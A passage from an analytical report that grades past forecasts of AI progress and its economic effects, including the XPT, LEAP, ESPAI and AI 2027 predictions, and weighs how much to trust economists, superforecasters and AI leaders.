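Amodei's "could" doesn't count as a forecast under the coding rules given earlier. His range may be closer to the economists' view than their unemployment figure suggests, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The economists expect 6% unemployment in 2030 even with rapid progress, but in that scenario only 59.1% of adults are working or looking for work, so 55.6% have jobs. If participation had stayed at the slow scenario's 61.5%, with the extra people looking for work and not finding it, unemployment would be just under the 10% at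 the bottom of Amodei's range. The economists and Amodei may disagree less about how many jobs AI would remove than about whether the people who lose them would keep looking for work.

Acemoglu's estimate is small because he multiplies the small share of the economy's work that AI will soon do profitably by the small saving on that work. For example, if AI took over tasks that make up 5% of the economy and cut their cost by 14%, productivity would rise by 0.7% in total. That is close to his result of 0.71% over ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares his result with Korinek's 18% a year, which would make the economy about five times as large after ten years.

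Aghion and Bunel reply to Acemoglu using his own framework, but assume that firms can profitably automate more tasks. They agree with him that the gains will probably be temporary unless AI also produces new ideas. Korinek and others object more fundamentally that AI able to do research would raise the growth rate itself, which a calculation based on today's tasks leaves out. The objection is sound, but it doesn't establish when such AI will arrive or how soon firms will use it, so Acemoglu could be right about the next ten years even if Korinek is right about an economy with AGI.

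### What 2026 can and cannot test

*Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, in The Business Times, reports that banks' year-end outlooks put US growth at 2.6% in 2026 and between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027. The 2026 figure equals the economists' median for moderate progress, and the whole 2027 range is below it, but a year or two of growth can't rule out any of the scenarios. For example, if growth averaged 2.5% in 2025 and 2026, an average of 3.8% over the next three years would still bring the five-year average to the rapid scenario's 3.3%.

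Growth in 2026 also came partly from building AI rather than using it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the models inside never make anyone more productive. NDTV's *AI Growing Fast, But Most Economists Say It Won't Create Jobs* describes an August World Economic Forum survey in which 78% of chief economists expected data-centre investment to contribute significantly to global growth, while 61% did not expect it to create many jobs. A strong year for GDP is therefore no evidence against Acemoglu's estimate, which was about productivity. The effect he estimated, 0.07 points a year, is also too small to see in annual data. Several years of clearly faster productivity growth with no other explanation would be evidence against his estimate.

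The evidence on jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it wasn't linked to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Davis reported in 2026 that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages hadn't fallen. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports that many economists blame high interest rates for rising graduate unemployment and suspect that companies cite AI to excuse layoffs they would have made anyway.

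These findings are consistent with a small effect on young workers or with none. They can't yet test Amodei's warning, which runs until 2030. Goldman Sachs's chief US economist, David Mericle, doesn't expect AI to displace workers faster before 2028, The Business Times reports. If he is right, unemployment would have to rise extremely quickly after that to reach Amodei's range by 2030. But in a January survey of chief economists described in IT-Online's *Resilience could waver on asset prices, debt, geoeconomic tensions* (2026), 57% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates over ten years, and 32% expected the opposite.

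Adoption should provide the earliest test, because the scenarios differ most there. Karger and colleagues estimate that people used generative AI in about 3% of American work hours in 2024. For 2030, the economists expect 8% with slow progress, 10% overall and 24% with rapid progress. LEAP's experts, answering a question on the same subject, expected 18%. A share above 15% in 2028 would suggest that the economists had overestimated the delays they wrote about. Figures showing heavy use at AI companies, such as Anthropic's for code, are weak evidence of wider adoption because those companies are the most likely to adopt their own products early. The scenarios with AGI can't be tested until AGI exists, so slow growth in 2026 doesn't count against them.

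### Whether to include economists, and how to weigh them

The case for leaving economists out is that their knowledge comes from earlier technologies. If AI can replace people at nearly every task, the history of electricity may be a poor guide, because AI, unlike an electric motor, could help invent its own successor. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past values. In February 2026, experts in LEAP gave rapid progress higher probabilities than the experts in the Karger study did, but their economic forecasts were similar. The forecasts may rest on sound economic reasoning, or forecasters may write down something near the historical average whatever they think of AI.

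The case for including economists is stronger. They give specific reasons for delay, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of how long a hospital takes to reorganise its work or whether a dismissed clerk looks for another job. Economists also know what the statistics count, which matters because falling participation can hide job losses from the unemployment rate. Including them makes little difference to a simple forecast of growth in 2030, since all four groups, the public among them, answered 2.4% or 2.5%. It matters for questions about a world with very capable AI.

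A publisher can swap the two groups' answers to see how much each difference matters. For growth in 2050, the economists' median forecasts are 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. Weighted by the economists' own scenario probabilities, these average 2.6%. Using the AI experts' probabilities instead still gives 2.6%. Keeping the economists' probabilities but using the AI experts' growth forecasts (2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3%) gives 3.6%. These results are approximate because they treat medians as averages, but they show that the choice of growth forecasts matters much more than the choice of scenario probabilities.

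A panel on economic effects should include more economists than the two in the twelve-seat rule, which suits a panel on AI in general. Half the seats would be reasonable. The publisher should ask every panelist what AI will be able to do and what economic effects would follow, giving the AI researchers more weight on the first question and the two groups equal weight on the second. Equal weights are a fallback, because neither group has a record of forecasting the effects of such AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute says it plans to compare the groups' accuracy as results come in, and the publisher should change the weights if one group does clearly better. Until then, she should print both groups' forecasts beside the combined one, because 3.5% and 5.3% growth would call for very different budgets.

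## How accurate past panels have been

Several panels have made forecasts for dates that have now passed, and researchers have compared these with what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

XPT put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

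Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance. On a bell curve, a gap that size separates the 50th percentile from the 57th. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

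Individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One rule predicts that nothing will change, and the other extends the recent trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Suppose an event has a true chance of 2% and a forecaster answers 2%. If the event doesn't happen, she gets a Brier score of 0.0004, while the no-change rule gets a perfect 0. If it does happen, she scores 0.96 and the rule scores 1. Her expected score is slightly better than the rule's (0.0196 against 0.02), but the rule will get the better score 49 times out of 50.

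Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the ranking into the top sixth. Weak evidence suggests that the medians beat a forecast of no change, but they did not beat a projection of the trend. Anyone publishing a panel's median for next year should therefore include a simple trend projection beside it.

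Both groups gave low probabilities to the AI results that followed.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

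The experts' median year for Olympiad gold was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, so they were five and ten years late.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The near-tie over all 38 questions therefore doesn't show that the two groups are equally good at forecasting AI. The experts did clearly better on the four AI results, but that is a very small sample.

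### The forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reviewed the results with the organisers a year later. Anyone could enter, and most of the 421 participants came through X and a newsletter. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, much earlier than the researchers in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) did.

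| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems in Python | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
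| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The first two medians were almost exactly right, though the timing of the survey probably helped. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. This raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered afterwards had to extrapolate much less. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after then aren't strictly comparable.

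Participants' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test. Epoch read the few dozen explanations participants wrote and suggests two causes. Some participants did not project the existing trend and said the tasks looked hard. Many also thought laboratories would avoid reporting high scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

The median forecast was too high only on SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in the benchmark may be part of the reason. Epoch put its error rate at 5% to 10%. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model could write correct code every time and still score well below 100%.

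Participants did worse on questions about the world outside benchmarks. They forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecast of a higher rating was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

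The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch calculates that tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the high end of the growth rates participants mentioned, would still have given only $19.2 billion. Participants overestimated public concern, however. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

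### LEAP's first results

AI has already reached or come close to several of LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026. Most of the comparisons below come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Measure | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below 32% for most panelists | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
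| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
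| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | About 4% for most panelists | 5.7% |

Benjamin Todd's review of LEAP forecasts concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that experts did better but still underestimated it, and that only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The review covers only a handful of LEAP's many questions, and Todd chose which ones. He is also a LEAP panelist and scores his own forecasts in the review. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so fast progress supports his case.

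The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, has less reason to flatter the optimists. But it also wrote, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent results suggest its median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. It based this mainly on LiveCodeBench Pro, where the median expert had expected a score of 33% at the end of 2030 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score almost immediately.

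That large gap comes from a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the Institute's post, so each problem was worth almost 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in total. By this count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI could already solve. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, possibly because he used a different set of problems.

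Some of the rise on FrontierMath may also come from Epoch's corrections, since a model's correct answer can't match an official answer that is wrong. By May, METR's figure had passed only the public's median. The revenue result is harder to discount, because nobody designed revenue as a test and a year-end forecast was already wrong by July.

### ESPAI's dated milestones

The longest test comes from the first ESPAI in 2016, which asked when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. Levermore (2023) checked the list in February 2023. ESPAI counts a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so he scored only the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He estimated that the median answers implied AI should be able to do about 9 of the tasks, and he judged that it could do 10. Some task descriptions are vague, so he gave a 90% range of 7 to 15.

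The total is close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On Levermore's list, eight tasks had reached the date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of doing them. AI could do four, including winning at poker and answering factual questions. It still couldn't fold laundry as well as a person, win at *StarCraft* or *Angry Birds*, or master Atari games after 20 minutes of training. Six other tasks came early, including writing simple Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Respondents had given AI an even chance of doing each of these by around 2026. Levermore concludes that AI advanced faster than respondents expected in text and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

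He gives the survey a Brier score of 0.21. The score worsened to 0.29 when he divided every predicted waiting time by 1.5, and to about 0.27 when he multiplied it by 1.5. So the respondents had the overall speed of progress roughly right.

The respondents were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Giving every task a 29% chance, which Levermore estimates was the respondents' average, would have scored 0.215, almost the same as their actual forecasts. This is partly due to his method. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents had named, so a task with perhaps a 40% chance could be counted as 10%.

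Grace and colleagues report that for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, respondents gave later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. A later date was reasonable for laundry, but AI Impacts kept tasks on the list whether or not AI could already do them. Its fitted curves start at zero probability on the day of the survey, so even a task that AI has already done gets a future date. Anyone scoring these rounds should first remove the tasks that were feasible when respondents answered.

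The largest apparent error is about mathematics. According to Todd, in December 2024 the median ESPAI respondent expected AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize type in about 2054. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems when OpenAI said, on 8 September 2026, that an unreleased model had solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 88 hours with thousands of agents working in parallel. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpoge had released AI-assisted work on related equations. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their approach and that OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

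That dispute is mainly about credit. The proof also has to be formally validated, which Todd says could take several years. Mathematicians have yet to confirm the later claim about the Riemann Hypothesis too. If either proof is correct, AI did within two years what the median respondent expected to take thirty. Until mathematicians have checked them, a scorer should mark the forecast as pending and record the date of each claim. LEAP's experts had expected such a result sooner than ESPAI's respondents, but their forecast had a looser condition. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

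### Why panels were slow on benchmarks

Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and both probably apply to other panelists. AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

His other mistake was about arithmetic. Suppose a score starts at 2.5% and doubles every six months. After a year it is 10%, a gain of 7.5 points. A forecaster who expects the same gain in the second year will predict 17.5%, but the score will be 40%. Doubling can't continue for long after that, because no score can exceed 100%. Benchmark scores therefore tend to stay low for a while, rise steeply and then level off, and a forecaster who looks only at the first stage will make predictions that are far too low.

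Superforecasters may also have been at a disadvantage because they earned their reputations mostly on geopolitical questions, where the safest answer is usually that little will change by the deadline. The rule of predicting no change did well in XPT for the same reason, but expecting little change made forecasts about AI benchmarks less accurate.

Forecasters have also sometimes been far too optimistic about AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reviews an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. When a forecast was too high, the result fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th percentile and its median. The author saw no obvious common cause for the misses.

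### Whether to move a panel's AGI dates earlier

A publisher who adjusts a panel's AGI date in proportion to past forecasting errors could get almost any date, depending on which forecast the correction is based on. In August 2025 Todd expected models to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, about five years later, and they reached 94% in about thirteen months, or about a fifth of that time. Dividing LEAP's wait for AGI by five would move its conditional median from 2050 to about 2031. But the 2025 survey's median for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, so a correction based on it would leave 2050 unchanged. For the 2016 ESPAI, Levermore's recalculation shows that shortening every wait would have made the forecasts worse.

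Several missed benchmarks are also weaker evidence than they appear to be, because the errors are correlated. Suppose a publisher sees a 30% chance of a fast future, in which AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035, and a 70% chance of a slow one, in which it has a 10% chance. Her overall probability of AGI by 2035 is 25%. She then learns that models have beaten a panel's forecast on one benchmark, which she thinks would happen 90% of the time in the fast future and 50% of the time in the slow one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of the fast future becomes:

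(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.44

A panelist's probability of AGI by 2035 rises to 32% after models beat the forecast on one benchmark. If they beat the forecasts on four benchmarks and she counts each as separate evidence, it rises to 51%. But the same few companies raised all four scores with the same methods. Once she knows the first result, she should expect models to have beaten the other three forecasts too, so her probability should stay much closer to 32%.

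Benchmarks are also an unrepresentative sample of the skills AI has to learn. Researchers build them for skills where they expect progress, and laboratories then train models to do well on them. Epoch mentions that some people's whole job is to raise a model's score on SWE-bench Verified. The 2016 ESPAI list covered a wider range of skills, including robotics, and AI achieved some of its tasks earlier than forecast and others later. The late ones matter more for predicting AGI, because AGI requires even the skills that take AI the longest to learn.

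The 25 Fields Medal winners who protested in September about the race to solve famous problems made a similar distinction within mathematics. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. AI could therefore reach the milestone in ESPAI's question well before it can do everything a mathematician does.

Todd says he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This only weakly supports late AGI dates, since most people who expect AGI by 2030 expected the same. The best evidence for earlier dates is that AI revenue and the use of AI at work both exceeded the forecasts, since both measure what people do with AI outside tests.

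Comparing the long-run views of more and less accurate forecasters is a more direct way to test whether short-run accuracy helps in judging long-run forecasts. So far, the two groups' views have been similar. In XPT, the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Among the 2025 forecasters, Epoch found that people who expected HLMI after 2030 scored only slightly better than people who expected it by then, and the difference could be due to chance.

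Forecasters can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean for AGI. Epoch calls this disagreement a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

A correction could also count the same evidence twice. LEAP's panelists gave their median of 2050 in April and May 2026, when people following AI already knew that models had beaten the forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so some panelists had presumably adjusted their dates.

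A publisher is justified in raising a panel's forecasts for next year's benchmarks, at least until the errors stop going in one direction. For AGI, the same errors justify taking early dates somewhat more seriously, as in the move from 25% to 32%, but not multiplying the wait by a fixed factor. It would be better to let the panel make the correction. The publisher could show a random half of the panelists how their own past forecasts turned out, then ask everyone about AGI again. If the half who saw their scores gave clearly earlier dates, the publisher would know that the other half hadn't taken their errors into account.

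Even this would not show whether the earlier dates were right. One of the first direct tests will come in 2030, when XPT's next group of questions comes due. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

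## How accurate individual leading figures have been

A panel produces a list of questions with every member's answers, but anyone checking a famous person's predictions has to choose which statements from interviews and posts to count. Counting only the failed promises of AI companies, or only the failed denials of their critics, would bias the track record. A fairer rule is to count any claim whose exact words are on record and whose deadline has passed, whether the speaker expected much or little from AI.

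### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

Critics of Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete usually point out that the number of radiologists has grown. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, counts the prediction as missed because the American total rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. An economist told Fortune (2026) that the number had grown by about 10% over ten years and that there was a "huge shortage". The Mayo Clinic employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

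These figures show that his advice was bad, but they don't quite test his forecast that AI would do better than radiologists. Hospitals could need more radiologists even if software read every scan better, for example because doctors ordered many more scans.

Hinton's later statements are better evidence. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The New Republic reports that he now expects AI to take another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. So the forecast failed by his own account. He still defends its direction, but nobody can score that claim because it has no deadline.

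### Amodei on code

In March 2025 Amodei said of AI writing 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". That period ended in September 2025. He also said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months, which is too hedged to count as a forecast (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

He didn't say whose code he meant, and whether his prediction came true depends on that. Six months after he made it, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to estimate the figure for the whole industry. A month later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* looked at Anthropic alone, using public statements and conversations with employees. Fortune (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* give later figures. "Merged" code is code that engineers have added to the company's shared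 codebase.

| Code counted | Time | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| All code, whole industry | Autumn 2025 | About 40% (Claude's estimate) |
| Code in actual use, whole industry | Autumn 2025 | 20–25% (Claude's estimate) |
| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% (Redwood Research's estimate) |
| American Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub | Study published January 2026 | About 29% |
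| Code at Anthropic | January 2026 | 70–90% (company spokesperson) |
| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% (company figure) |

None of these figures shows that the share had reached 90% by September 2025. But the share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits just before Amodei made his prediction, so he was right that it would rise very fast.

His defence of the forecast is harder to accept than the forecast itself. Redwood Research quotes him as saying in the autumn of 2025 that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true "on many teams", though not uniformly. Redwood Research believes that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Saying that the prediction had not come true on time would have been more useful, because publishers could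 then trust his next claim about his own company a little more.

The Daring Fireball blog post *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged Amodei's prediction less harshly. A year earlier the blogger had expected to laugh at it, but in March 2026 he thought AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines of code. One reason is that people now use AI to write programs that nobody would otherwise have written. This raises AI's share of the code without taking any work away from programmers, though Amodei had made the prediction while answering a question about jobs.

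To give the claim a Brier score, someone has to supply a probability. Redwood Research interprets "three to six months" as a median of about 4.5 months and a 65% chance within six, which would score 0.65² = 0.42. Amodei did give a probability for a different forecast that evening, saying he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. That forecast can't be scored until March 2029 unless it comes true sooner.

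### Musk on AI smarter than any human

jessicata quotes Musk as saying in 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year", and grades this "mostly false". The grade is tentative because AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and Musk didn't say which tasks he meant. If the grade is right, his "probably" earns a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than answering 50%.

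### The sceptics under the same rule

Marcus has one clear success. He forecast that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks, a set of difficult tests he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. jessicata judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but not any four. A reader thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably also do the programming task, which is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's instructions. Marcus would still be right in that case. He deserves credit for naming a number and a date, but most difficult things don't happen in any given year, so one such success is weak evidence of foresight, as are the no-change rule's good scores in XPT.

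LeCun's best-known claim, that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI, can't be graded as a forecast because it has no deadline. Someone could prove it false by building such a system, but it can't be confirmed by any particular date. AI Forecast Ledger lists his view that human-level AI is about a decade away, which is still open. Comparing optimists with sceptics is generally difficult for this reason, since optimists who name dates are marked wrong when those dates pass, while sceptics who say "never" aren't graded until AI proves them wrong.

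Marcus's other claim was a reply to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whom Todd names as one of the few people who foresaw AI's recent results in mathematics. Todd reports that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast of July 2025 "pure fantasy". The list by jessicata quotes Schmidt as saying in 2025 that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were "likely" to emerge within a year. If Marcus was replying to that statement, the deadline was July 2026. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, and Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

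A strict grader could therefore mark Schmidt wrong by two months and Marcus right. But if the proofs hold up, Schmidt was much closer to what happened. Graders should also record how late the event was, because hits and misses alone don't show this difference.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the mathematical olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both gave a probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025, whereas none of the claims so far had a usable probability. Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gives his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16% or more, based on an exchange in November 2021. When Christiano later wrote to Yudkowsky, he treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

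Yudkowsky and Christiano had worded the bet slightly differently. Yudkowsky had spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 that could win gold under exam conditions. Christiano asked for his own wording on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, because it was more precise.

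In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. OpenAI also announced a gold-level result. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. One commenter on Christiano's post at first doubted that OpenAI's result met the terms, but another later reported that the market had settled as "yes" and that Christiano had confirmed it.

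| Outcome | Christiano's Brier score (8%) | Yudkowsky's Brier score (16%) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold (what happened) | 0.92² = 0.85 | 0.84² = 0.71 | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| AI does not win gold | 0.08² = 0.006 | 0.16² = 0.026 | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |

Both scores are poor because both men thought AI would probably fail. Yudkowsky's is better because he gave twice the probability to what happened. A reader who had considered them equally good judges should now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance of being the better one, if she takes the numbers at face value. If the best systems had fallen one point short, she would have moved slightly towards Christiano, even though AI would have been almost exactly as good at mathematics.

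Yudkowsky's lead could also disappear quickly. If the two gave 8% and 16% to other events that then didn't happen, each one would move the odds back by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, so eight of them would be enough to cancel the lead.

Christiano had warned before the result that even a factor of two might be too much. Each of them had spent at most a few hours on the question, and he was relying on intuition about a field he had never worked in. He also thought other questions would be better tests of their deeper disagreements, but they had failed to find any on which their forecasts differed. One commenter would have shifted the relative weights by only about 5%.

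The result is stronger evidence about AI than about either forecaster. Christiano had written that a win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. His 8% was also close to the 8.6% XPT's experts gave, so the result counts against a widely shared view, not just his.

A forecaster can also be right for the wrong reasons. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admits that he underestimated AI, but points out that Yudkowsky had not expected the great advances to come from simply scaling up neural networks. Yudkowsky had seemed to expect someone to discover a revolutionary "key". Someone who is right about the result but wrong about the mechanism may do badly on later questions that depend on the mechanism.

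### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contained many forecasts, which makes it more informative than a single remark. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They concluded in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this figure to about 75%.

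For each measure they estimated a multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that real progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. At 0.65, a year of real progress equals about eight months of progress in the scenario.

OpenAI, for example, was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that figure only in October. Growth that was predicted to take two months took about six, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. The scenario also had the best score on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or 19% of the predicted gain. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

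The overall figure depends on how the multipliers are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category and got between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because categories with many predictions then count for more. They thought equal weighting was a worse indicator and gave the lower range as their main result, which was also less flattering to them.

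Some of the shortfall comes from errors in the assumed starting point or in the prediction itself. Progress on METR's task lengths was at 66% of the pace shown in the forecasters' published graph, which contained a mistake, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of their model. AI's contribution to software research also looks behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters now think it was smaller in early 2025 than they had assumed.

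The scenario reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 51 months (33 / 0.65), until mid-2029. At 75%, it would take 44 months, until the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect it to take longer than this division suggests, because they think companies' computing power and staff will grow more slowly. That adjustment moved their February estimate from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

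A pace below 100% doesn't mean that the two were too optimistic in their real forecasts, because the scenario's dates were earlier than their medians. They also did the grading themselves, which matters most for predictions without numbers.

### What "six months" has meant

Todd found the heads of AI companies slightly optimistic, and writes that someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Amodei's claim about code roughly fits that range if he meant Anthropic, where the share had passed 80% after fourteen months, but the fit is much less certain if he meant the whole industry.

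This is a helpful rule of thumb for short forecasts, but Todd's review covers only 18 months, so it could not yet include a six-month forecast that takes three years to come true. The rule is also not much help with AGI. If someone expects AGI in four years, multiplying the wait by one to three gives a range of four to twelve years, and most experts on a panel would already agree with some part of that range.

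Amodei's account of his own record is similarly loose, with a large margin of error for the three years it covers. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress over that period had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there".

Even the optimists underestimated how much money AI would earn and attract. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews praises the 2025 forecasts of Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two AI policy researchers, but notes that they mostly erred by underestimating revenue. He adds that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, while the actual figure was heading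 for $650–700 billion. A forecaster's predictions may therefore need to be adjusted down for AI capabilities but up for spending on AI.

### Why ledgers of famous predictions mislead

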